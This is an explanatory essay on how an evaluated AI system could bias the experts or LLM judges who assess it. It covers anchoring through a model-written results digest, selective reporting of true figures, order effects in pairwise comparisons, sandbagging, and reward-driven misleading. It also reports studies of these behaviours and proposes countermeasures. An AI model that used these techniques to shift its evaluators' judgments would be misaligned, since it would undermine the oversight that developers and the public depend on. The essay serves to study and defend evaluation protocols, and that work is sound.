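# How an AI system under evaluation can shift its evaluators' judgments through the elicitation protocol

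## What an elicitation protocol is and how the evaluated system can reach it

An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for collecting the judgments that a decision will be based on. It consists of the questions, their order, what the evaluators read beforehand, the response options and the rule for combining the answers. The evaluators, who give the judgments, are usually people, but AI developers also use language models, called LLM judges, to grade the outputs of other models. The evaluated system is the AI model being judged.

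Developers need such judgments because tests eventually can't rule out a capability on their own. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which the company could rule out, without further argument, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. The company still ruled it out, based mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

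Expert panels have long done similar work in fields where data are scarce. In *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) recommend two protocols to people who make conservation decisions. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, see the group's other answers and the reasons for them, and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Each expert makes a private estimate, the group discusses the first round, and each expert revises. The organisers then combine the second-round answers mathematically instead of pressing for consensus.

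This care is worthwhile because experts rarely have a finished probability in mind. According to Wintle and colleagues, the procedure partly shapes the belief it elicits. For instance, experts estimating the effect of a conservation measure give one figure when asked about deaths and an inconsistent one when asked about survival. A cue is a feature, such as this difference in wording, that shifts a judgment without bearing on the truth.

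AI researchers also use "elicitation" to mean capability elicitation, which is getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word in this sense. It describes better prompts, access to tools, and repeated attempts from which testers keep the best, and does not deal with expert panels. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test of its abilities, is a problem for capability elicitation because it distorts the test score. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes sandbagging from a model's presenting itself as safer than it is. Evaluators can also go wrong later, when they read the scores, samples and reports, even if every score is sound.

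### Three kinds of question

In an interval question, the evaluator gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies inside the range. An expert might answer "between 4% and 20%, most likely 10%, and I am 80% sure". Such a range is called a credible interval. Wintle and colleagues advise letting experts choose their own confidence level, because people tend to give ranges of similar width whatever level they are asked for. An analyst can then adjust the ranges to a common level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this format to AI risk. Experts estimate how likely a criminal group with access to a model is to succeed at a given step of an attack, given the hardest benchmark task that the model can solve.

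A pairwise comparison is easier for the evaluator, who sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. Many such choices are combined into a ranking. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of this kind, GDPval-AA, on 220 professional tasks. The comparisons are blind, so the judge does not know which model produced which output, and the results are summarised as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Claude Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by about 144 points, which gives an expected win rate of about 70%.

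To estimate from a reference class, an evaluator starts with similar past cases, works out how often the event happened among them (the base rate), and adjusts for whatever is different now. Murray and colleagues, for example, first use historical frequencies and incident reports to estimate the risk of a cyberattack without AI, then have experts judge what a language model adds. An expert may well use a reference class to answer an interval question, and the answer then has the weaknesses of both methods.

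In an invented example that will recur, nine experts estimate the probability that a model, M, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. A pooled estimate of 15% or more blocks M's release. The question resembles one from Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, treats that question as the most crucial in the survey.

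Here a low estimate makes release possible, so M stands to gain from looking less capable. On a leaderboard such as GDPval-AA, it would gain from looking better. Experimenters have induced such underperformance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which a model with the stated goal of advancing mathematical research did worse on a test when its instructions added that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The developer can also gain from underperformance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) points to regulation restricting the deployment of capable models as a reason to hide what they can do.

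### Random error, systematic bias and gaming

The nine experts will disagree, partly for reasons peculiar to each. One misremembers a test result; another has had a bad week with the model. Write expert $i$'s estimate as

$$x_i = p + b + e_i$$

where $p$ is the estimate that well-informed experts would reach without any cue, $b$ is a shift that all of them share, and $e_i$ is the expert's own random error. Averaging over $n$ experts shrinks the random part, whose standard deviation falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ if the errors are independent. It does nothing to $b$, the systematic bias.

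Suppose that $p$ is 17%, so that the panel ought to block M, and that individual errors have a standard deviation of six percentage points. The average of nine estimates then has a standard deviation of two points, and if the errors are normally distributed, it falls below 15% about 16% of the time. If a cue lowers every estimate by three points, M passes 69% of the time. A larger panel increases the cue's effect. With 36 experts, M passes about 2% of the time without the cue and 84% of the time with it. Wintle and colleagues likewise note that averaging is most powerful when individual estimates fall on both sides of the truth, and that a group whose estimates do not may be precise and wrong.

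Gaming is behaviour by the evaluated system that changes $b$ without changing $p$. If M solves harder problems and the experts raise their estimates, the protocol is working. If M writes up the same work in a halting, apologetic style and the estimates drop, the style has caused a change that the evidence did not warrant. Bias without gaming is also common. For example, a badly chosen survey heading written by staff can bias every respondent's answers without any involvement from M.

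All of this can happen without M having any goals. Training on judgments scores many outputs and makes the kinds of behaviour that score highly more likely. Suppose evaluators slightly prefer a confident tone. Between two answers of equal quality, they pick the confident one a little more often, so each update makes confidence a little more common. After enough updates, the model sounds sure of itself whether or not it is right, and nothing in the process needs to represent the evaluators' weakness as a weakness for this to happen.

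Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, an ordinary method in which a model learns from a reward that stands in for human approval. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The researchers had not set out to produce a misleading model. A detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a deliberately planted flaw did no better than chance on their models. Evaluators can therefore be approving wrong answers even when a search for deceptive intent finds nothing.

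Selection also works on machine-made scores. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three frontier models write programs for graphics chips in a loop that kept each new version only if it scored better than the last on a known set of test configurations. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Of 53 programs that improved on the starting version, 16 did not keep the gain on a configuration outside the loop. Gallego's audit traced nine of the 16 to tuning for the particular configurations under test, two to code that was wrong outside them, and the other five to ordinary overfitting or hardware limits. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 described its specialised code path as "the benchmark case". Another of its programs ran at about a third of the original speed in an untested mode that the model had never mentioned in its reasoning over ten rounds. A timing harness differs greatly from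 a panel of experts, so the failure rate does not carry over, but the same mechanism applies wherever someone repeatedly keeps whatever scored best.

### What gaming requires

A system can game the protocol only if three conditions hold together. The first is a channel through which the system's behaviour reaches the evaluator. If the nine experts worked only from test scores that other people had produced and compiled, M's prose style could not influence them.

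The system's behaviour must also fit the experts' bias. A halting style lowers their estimates only if they read hesitancy as inability. A capable model could achieve this fit by applying public research on human judgment, or training can favour the right habit without the model knowing about the bias. The literature on LLM judges illustrates both possibilities. These judges are known to favour answers for their position, for their length or because the judge itself wrote them, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that automated loops for improving prompts ended up mimicking the judge's own phrasing.

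Finally, either an incentive that the system responds to or selection pressure has to push the behaviour in that direction. On incentives, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b favoured its grader over the user even before the experimenters trained it to favour either. Selection pressure can arise without training. If M's developer has the panel assess five versions and releases the one with the lowest estimate, the developer has selected for whatever lowered the estimate, including any cues.

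A system can suit its grader by luck. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 grade its successor, Opus 4.8, on adherence to the company's written principles, and cautioned that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to adherence. The company did not think this explained much of Opus 4.8's high score. If the resemblance did raise the score, the score would be biased, but this would be gaming only if training or intention had produced the resemblance for the sake of the grade.

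### The channels and how far the system controls them

| Channel | In the invented example | M's control |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged | Samples of M's research work | Full over the content; none over which samples the experts see |
| Self-descriptions | M's answers about its own limits | Full over the content; none over whether anyone asks |
| Explanations and summaries for evaluators | M's digest of its test results | Partial: staff choose the sources and can correct the draft |
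| Help with the evaluation | M's code for running and scoring the tests | Partial where staff delegate work to M; none where they do not |

The judged outputs are the widest channel, because every evaluation of this kind needs them. They matter most when the judgments feed back into training. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) observe that the model under training writes the answers that evaluators compare, and that a choice between two answers records which one is better but not why. They built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". The LLM judge did not favor the word, and between versions with similar content it chose the one without it 79% of the time. But because it chose the better answers, which tended to contain the word, a reward model trained on its choices learned to reward the word itself. Picking the top-scoring answer out of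 16 raised the share containing the word from 20% to 60%, and further training raised it to 100%. Because the researchers planted the link between quality and keyword, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens unprompted.

When the system describes itself, it has as much freedom over content, and the evaluator has less to check the answer against. To measure how well Opus 4.8 could tell tests from real use, Anthropic asked it to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests. The company noted that a malicious model could easily sandbag this measurement. An expert who asks M whether it could do a junior researcher's job faces the same risk, unless there is work to compare with the answer.

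An evaluated system has only partial control over explanations and summaries because other people also handle them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how much a language model would help criminals create malware. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate. The material included task descriptions that the organisers had generated with input from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that one of the benchmark's creators had reviewed. The experts were judging a hypothetical model, but the results also showed where Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood on the resulting curve, so it had helped write background material for the estimates that readers would use to place it. Nothing in the pilot suggests that its wording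 shifted the estimates.

An evaluated system reaches furthest into the protocol when it helps with the evaluation itself. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. The company judged the risk insignificant in this case, mainly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. That reason addresses deliberate interference better than it addresses habits that training has favoured. Models can also serve on the panel itself. Murray and colleagues use language models as additional estimators in their risk-modelling method, after checking the models' results against those of human experts.

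The system normally cannot control the rest of a protocol. M does not write the question, set the 15% threshold, choose the response options or decide how to pool nine answers, and in a pairwise comparison it cannot choose whether its answer comes first. Biases in those parts can help or harm M, but M cannot exploit them by changing the parts. However, if staff have M write the script that shuffles the answers or drafts the questionnaire, M gains partial control over the order or wording.

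## Anchoring in interval questions

M cannot change the question that the nine experts answer, but it can show them a number first. Suppose its digest of the test results mentions that it completed 2% of one set of long research tasks without help. A few minutes later, the experts estimate the probability that M could replace an entry-level researcher. The 2% could act as an anchor, which is a number that someone sees before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards itself. The figure may be accurate, and it may deserve some weight as evidence. It acts as a cue only to the extent that it moves the experts further than the evidence warrants.

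*Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave in 1974. The experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65.

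A simple model treats such an answer as a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-w)\times\text{own estimate} + w\times\text{anchor}$$

The person's own estimate is what they would have answered without the anchor, and the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. In the wheel experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced answers 20 points apart, which implies that $w$ is about 0.36 and the own estimate is about 34%.

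Now take an expert whose own estimate for M is 20%, comfortably above the 15% that blocks release. With an anchor of 2% and a weight of 0.3, the expert answers

$$0.7\times 20\% + 0.3\times 2\% = 14.6\%$$

and M passes. Any weight above 0.28 would have the same result. If the average own estimate on the panel is 20% and all nine experts read the same digest, they share a downward shift of 5.4 points, which averaging cannot remove. The model also implies that the experts will disagree less, because the anchor pulls in high estimates further than low ones. A standard deviation of six points between experts would shrink to 4.2, so the panel would look more united than it is.

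### Why a number pulls an estimate

*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) sets out four accounts of anchoring. These accounts matter to protocol designers because they imply different remedies.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People adjust from the anchor and stop as soon as they reach a value they find plausible. Given an anchor of 2%, an expert who considers anything from 12% to 30% plausible would stop near 12%. On this account, the anchor has a stronger effect on a more uncertain expert, because the edge of a wider plausible range is closer to the anchor.

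Selective accessibility explains anchoring by what the expert remembers. To judge whether 2% could be right, the expert looks for reasons why it might be, and so recalls occasions when M failed. Those memories are still fresh when the expert makes the estimate. If this is how anchoring works, asking for evidence against the anchor should reduce the effect. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, report some success with instructions that lead people to consider values other than the anchor, whereas knowing about anchoring does not by itself reduce it.

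In the scale-distortion account, an anchor can change the expert's estimate without changing their view of M. A small number makes other numbers seem large by comparison, so after reading 2%, the expert may feel they are already expressing serious concern by answering 14%. The estimate could then fall while the expert's written reasons stayed the same, and someone comparing the two might notice the mismatch.

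The fourth account is that people take the anchor as a conversational hint. They assume that whoever mentioned the number had a reason to, which is sensible when they know little. If so, the effect should weaken when the number is plainly random, and Holm and colleagues cite a review of willingness-to-pay studies that found smaller effects for such anchors. A figure in M's digest would not look random. If staff circulate the digest, the experts may also reasonably assume that staff considered the figure relevant.

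Researchers have found support for more than one of these accounts, and several processes may operate at once. The weight $w$ describes their combined result, so it can't be used to tell which of them produced it.

### Measuring the weight

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced the usual way to measure the effect. A calibration group first answers the questions without any anchor. The researchers then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors, so that the two are equally extreme by the standards of ordinary respondents. New participants say whether the true value is above or below one of the anchors and then give an estimate. The anchoring index is

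$$\text{AI} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. If everyone follows the linear model with the same weight, their own estimates cancel and the index equals $w$. Across the questions Jacowitz and Kahneman used, the index ranged from 0 to 0.93, so no single weight describes anchoring in general. The 0.3 in M's case is an assumption. An organisation could replace it with a measurement by giving two groups of similar experts digests that differ in one number.

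### Effects on the width and shape of a range

An interval question asks for several numbers, and an anchor can move all of them. Suppose an expert's own range runs from 8% to 36% around a best guess of 20%. If the 2% anchor moves every figure 30% of the way towards it, the range becomes 6.2% to 25.8%, and its width drops from 28 points to just under 20. A reader would conclude that the expert was more certain. The upper limit falls by about ten points, nearly twice as far as the best guess, which matters if the developer bases a cautious release rule on the upper limit. Holm and colleagues point out, however, that a distant anchor might instead stretch someone's distribution towards itself, while one close to the centre might compress it.

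In one experiment, 732 people in the United States estimated what a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome had cost on one Saturday in February 2023. Four groups first judged whether the average price was above or below an anchor of either \$134 or \$546. These were the lowest and highest real prices for that night, but participants weren't told this. Two of these groups then estimated the average price, and the other two drew a histogram of the prices. A fifth group drew the histogram without seeing an anchor. Accurate answers earned up to \$5.

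People who stated an average gave \$292 after the low anchor and \$481 after the high one, a gap of \$189. The averages implied by the histograms were \$339 and \$418, a gap of about \$80, so the effect was 2.4 times as large when people stated the average directly. The anchoring index, which uses medians, was 0.53 for stated averages and 0.16 for histograms. In M's case, a weight of 0.53 would lower the expert's 20% to 10.5%, and a weight of 0.16 would lower it to 17.1%, so whether M passed would depend on the form of the question.

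Those weights come from members of the public guessing hotel prices, and the linear model fits even those guesses only roughly. The group without an anchor drew histograms with an average of \$363. The high anchor pulled the average about 30% of the way from that figure to the anchor, and the low anchor only about 10%. Earlier researchers also found stronger effects for anchors above the truth than for anchors below it. If that holds for capability estimates, a system that benefits from a low estimate will find it harder to shift its evaluators than one that benefits from a high estimate. At a weight of 0.1, the expert's 20% becomes 18.2%, and the panel still blocks M.

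Both anchors also narrowed the histograms. Their average standard deviation was \$151 without an anchor, \$141 after the low anchor and \$134 after the high one. Relative to the mean, only the high anchor reduced the spread, because the low anchor also lowered the mean. Without an anchor, the histograms had a longer tail on the expensive side, with a skewness of 0.36. The high anchor reduced the skewness to 0.05, making them nearly symmetrical, while the low anchor's change to 0.48 could have been chance. These participants were describing how prices vary between hotels, whereas a credible interval describes an expert's uncertainty about one quantity. The narrowing therefore suggests, but does not show, that an anchor could make experts on a panel overconfident.

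The experiment also illustrates why checking accuracy can fail to reveal an anchor. Without an anchor, people overestimated the true average price of \$279.50, so the low anchor moved their histograms closer to the truth.

Stating a range instead of a single figure offers no obvious protection against anchoring. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments comparing single-number anchors with ranges, such as asking whether someone wants a computer priced within \$800–1,200. Both kinds produced clear effects, with no significant difference between them. If M's digest said that it completes "between 1% and 3%" of long tasks, staff should expect the range to anchor judgments about as strongly as "2%" would.

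### The four-step question

An interval question asks experts for four things in a fixed order: the lowest value, the highest value, a best guess, and a confidence level. Letting experts choose the confidence level is meant to make their ranges less overconfident, and asking for the limits first is meant to stop them from anchoring on their best guess.

The evidence for the first aim is fairly good. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies with a total of 79 specialists in public health and ecology. When standardized to 80% confidence, the specialists' ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. They were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research, where 80% ranges often contained the truth less than half the time. Two of the studies compared the four-step question with a three-step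 version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be very small.

Splitting the range into separate questions also helps. People who give a single 80% range are more overconfident than people who separately name one value they are 90% sure the truth exceeds and another they are 90% sure it does not exceed. People probably think of more evidence when they consider each end by itself. This supports asking about the limits one at a time, but it doesn't show when to ask for the best guess.

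Block and Harper's results count against the second aim. Participants who wrote down a best guess before giving a range were better calibrated than those who didn't, whereas anchoring on the guess should have made their ranges too narrow. For unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, about 35% of 50% ranges contained the truth when people had not first written a best guess, compared with 42% to 47% when they had. In a later experiment, keeping a best guess in mind without writing it down made no difference. Block and Harper suspected that seeing their own guess on paper made people realise how little they knew, and people who had written one did rate their ability lower.

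Researchers have since compared the two orders in three online experiments, in which members of the public answered questions with percentages. Asking for the limits first had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, on confidence or on calibration. Writing the best guess first did not improve calibration either, although it had for Block and Harper. In all three experiments, ranges adjusted to 80% contained the truth between 62% and 67% of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by 0.285 standard deviations in the pooled data, but eight of the nine separate comparisons showed no significant difference. The participants were not experts, and more than half of those in the third experiment failed an attention check. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on the order of the steps to improve calibration.

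The order of the questions offers even less protection against an anchor that comes from outside. The four-step format guards against anchoring on a number the expert produces while answering, but M's 2% comes before the first step. That step asks for the lowest plausible value, and 2% is a ready answer.

The fourth step can also pass an outside anchor's influence on to the analyst. To convert a range to a common 80% level, analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 and divide by the stated confidence. An expert who gives 8% to 36% around 20%, with 60% confidence, ends up with an upper limit of

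$$20\% + 16\%\times\frac{80}{60} \approx 41.3\%$$

If the same expert states 90% confidence, the upper limit is only 34.2%. Anything that makes experts feel surer therefore narrows the final range, even if the limits they wrote down stay the same. Block and Harper found that seeing another person's estimates made participants surer of their own ability to estimate the quantities. They rated it at 5.12 out of 10, compared with 4.30 among those who saw no estimate, but were no more accurate. In an exchange published in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Jon Baron doubts that any mathematical correction for narrow ranges will work consistently, because the problem is psychological.

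### Replacing one anchor with many numbers

Welsh and Begg's More-Or-Less Elicitation tool repeatedly shows the expert two random values from a very wide starting range and asks which is closer to the truth and how sure the expert is. It narrows the range only if the expert is certain. For example, if the expert is certain that 95 is closer than 240, the tool removes everything above 240. The tool turns each answer into an estimate between the two values, then averages the estimates. For instance, 90% confidence that 100 is closer than 200 produces an estimate of 110. The expert sees so many numbers that no single earlier one should dominate their judgment.

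In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, Clausen and Welsh (2018) tested the MOLE elicitation tool against a deliberate anchor. Sixty-two people predicted how many points teams would score in upcoming Australian football matches. Before each prediction, they judged whether the team would score more or less than a given number between 20 and 300. Their answers correlated with this anchor at 0.27 when they estimated the score directly, but at only 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, when they used the MOLE.

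However, predictions were less accurate with the tool, with an average error of 46.3 points compared with 39.9 without it, although the tool's estimates tracked the differences between matches somewhat better. Welsh and Begg had found more accurate best guesses with the tool in their own four experiments. Clausen and Welsh attribute the larger error to the wide range of values that the tool considers. Arithmetic suggests that this would be a serious problem for small probabilities. Suppose an expert is sure that the answer is 20% and always picks the nearer of two values drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. The value chosen in the first round averages about 34%, because far more of the range lies above 20% than below it. Later rounds bring the average closer to 20% only as the expert rules values out.

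In M's case, this error would favour blocking release, but it would help a system that was trying to get a high rating. A narrower starting range, perhaps 0 to 40%, would reduce the problem. Whoever chose that range would influence the answer, so staff should not take it from M's digest.

### LLM judges that see an earlier score

Numbers in the material can also affect LLM judges. When a judge assesses a revised answer, the software may leave the previous version's score in its input. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models as judges of 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 meant acceptance. In the first condition, they received only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second,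 they were also told that the text was a revision. In the third, they were told this as well as which attempt it was and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4.

The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share of accepted texts dropped by 22 percentage points. All eight are older models, so the size of these effects may differ in the judges that developers use now.

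The linear model describes these results poorly. In a closer look at one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told it was a revision, and about 4.36 when also shown a prior score. The rating was almost the same whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, although a weighted average would have changed with it. The judge may have responded to the implication that someone had already rejected the text. Because the third condition also added an attempt number, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the history.

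Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two simple remedies, but neither reduced the total effect on scores. They tested both on a single summarisation task with GPT-4.1, where the history lowered the score by 0.43 points without either remedy. The drop was 0.46 points when they told the judge to ignore prior scores, and 0.63 when they required step-by-step analysis against each criterion. Telling the judge to ignore prior scores did stop the size of the prior score from affecting the result, but having a history still lowered the score.

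The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. Without the warning, seeing a wrong earlier label cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 68% on messages that the original classifier had labelled correctly. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the wrong label. An organisation would therefore need to test a warning on its own judge and task. If the judge does not need the earlier score, leaving it out is simpler.

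### What the evaluated system would have to control

To supply an anchor, M must get a number into something the evaluators read before they settle on an estimate. Its digest is the most obvious place, but its answers about its own limits would also work, as would the research samples if they contained figures about M's performance. The number should be on the same scale as the answer, since anchors work better when they resemble the quantity being estimated. M could do this without controlling the interval question or lying, for example by reporting a true figure for the hardest set of tasks and leaving out the easier ones.

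Interested parties commonly supply numbers. The handbook chapter *Anchoring effect* opens with a judge who is weighing mixed evidence and remembers that the prosecutor demanded 34 months. The judge knows which side the prosecutor is on, but experts who read a digest may not know that M wrote it or which figures the digest left out.

Staff can interrupt this by choosing the figures themselves, giving the results of every test in a fixed table, or collecting sealed first estimates before anyone opens the digest. Even if they remove M's text, staff can still introduce an anchor through the title of a survey or the labels in a table.

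### How far expertise limits the effect

People who know more about a subject seem to be less affected by anchors. In Clausen and Welsh's experiment, how closely people followed Australian football correlated with anchoring at −0.46. Among those who rarely or never followed it, direct estimates correlated with the anchors at 0.58 on average. Among people at the middle of the sample, the average correlation was close to zero. This fits the insufficient-adjustment account, in which people who know more have a narrower range of plausible values.

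Relying on that protection for M's panel would be unwise. Clausen and Welsh themselves note that organisations turn to experts when uncertainty is greatest, which is also when anchors can have the most influence. Other researchers have found anchoring in specialists making judgments in their own field. Even people who know the facts well may be susceptible. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors shifted people's judgments of recent behaviour, so a member of staff who used M all last month could still be swayed by a suggestion about how many hours it saved.

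Expertise also does little to reduce overconfidence. When researchers compared information-technology professionals with students on questions about the industry, the professionals' ranges were centred closer to the truth but narrower, and the two groups were about equally overconfident.

The basic effect has replicated well. About 5,000 people in many laboratories answered four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, and the anchors again clearly shifted their estimates, though by less than in the original. The replication told participants that the true value was above or below the anchor, so some of the shift was reasonable.

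Results for plainly irrelevant numbers are much less consistent. In one experiment, people who had written down the last digits of their social security number offered more for products if the digits were high. Some later attempts found a similar pattern, but two that produced the number by rolling dice in front of the participants found no effect. Another experiment, in which the numbers merely happened to be in view, also failed to replicate with a much larger sample. These failures are reassuring about stray page numbers but less so about M's 2%, because the experts have good reason to think that a figure from the test results is relevant.

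## Order effects in pairwise comparisons

An evaluator who only picks the better of two answers does not state a number, so an anchor has less effect. But one answer has to come first, and the order can affect the choice. Suppose M's developer also wants to rank M on a leaderboard and has evaluators compare its answers with those of a rival model, N. Here M gains from looking better. If M's answer always came first and the evaluators tended to prefer whichever answer they read first, M would rank higher than its answers deserved. This tendency is an order effect, which researchers also call position bias when the choice is between two answers.

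### A model of quality and order

The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\theta_i-\theta_j$$

The left side is the log-odds of a win. When the strengths are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the win rate is 50%. A difference of 0.3 gives a win rate of 57.4%. Elo ratings use a different scale for the same quantity, where 0.3 is about 52 points.

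In taste tests, people may prefer a food simply because they tried it first, much as sports teams win more often at home. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set out the extension that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977 to allow for this. In log-odds, it adds an order effect $\gamma$ when competitor $i$ comes first and subtracts it when $i$ comes second:

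$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\theta_i-\theta_j\pm\gamma$$

A positive $\gamma$ means that evaluators lean towards the first answer, and a negative one means that they lean towards the second.

Suppose M's answer is better than N's by 0.3 in log-odds, and the order effect adds 0.5 in favor of whichever answer comes first. With M first, the log-odds are 0.8 and M wins 69% of the time. With M second, they are −0.2 and M wins 45% of the time, so the better answer loses more often than it wins. If each order is used half the time, M wins 57.0% of the time, close to the 57.4% it would win with no order effect.

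| Quality difference | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average of both orders | No order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 69.0% | 45.0% | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 95.3% |

Order matters most when the answers are close in quality. With an order effect of 0.5 in log-odds, moving from second place to first raises an answer's win rate by 24 points if the two are evenly matched, but by less than 5 if the quality difference is 3, because the better answer then wins nearly every time in either position. The worse answer can win more than half the time only if the order effect is larger than the quality difference. Order effects are therefore a particular problem at the top of a leaderboard, where rivals tend to be close. An order effect of 0.5 would raise the rating of a model that always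 came first by 87 Elo points, more than half of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA.

### Order effects in people

Position also affects human choices, but the size and direction of the effect vary. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues ranked items more accurately from crowdworkers' choices when their model accounted for irrelevant factors such as an item's place on the screen. Annotators comparing answers for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training language models, favoured the later answer by a margin of only 5.1%. In *First Is Best*, people associated the first of two options more strongly with being better (an effect size of $r$ = 0.38), but their stated preferences did not favour it.

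The effect was much larger in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where human judges chose between two sides of a debate. They picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the model, this corresponds to an order effect of about 0.45 and a quality difference of less than 0.1, so speaking order influenced the judges more than which side was correct. In a debate, though, the order also determines who can reply to whom, so the result may not apply to comparisons of two finished answers.

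A change elsewhere in the procedure can reverse the order effect. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people chose between two AI agents. Those who answered a survey before choosing tended to choose the first agent, while those who chose before the survey tended to choose the second, which they had encountered more recently.

Order also affects some annotators more than others. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes some careless annotators who always choose the same side and others who do so only when too confused or tired to decide. Its model gives each annotator a separate order term and assumes that most are zero. A panel's small average bias toward one side could therefore come from a few annotators with a strong bias.

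### Order effects in LLM judges

Researchers have known about position bias in LLM judges since using LLMs as judges became popular. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported it in 2023, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites a range of 25% to 75% from their work with GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

Many newer judges are less affected by order. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed judges 500 pairs of answers with the answer people preferred placed first, then swapped the order. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 52.8% of its initially correct verdicts after the swap, while DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed between 7.9% and 9.6%. This measure misses some of the bias, because a judge that favours the second answer would often have been wrong before the swap, and those cases aren't counted.

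In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had three judges compare 27,734 pairs of answers, with the order within each pair randomized. GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. If every pair had been evenly matched, Claude's rate would imply an order effect of about 0.46 in log-odds towards the second answer. Some pairs must have been unequal, so the real effect is probably larger.

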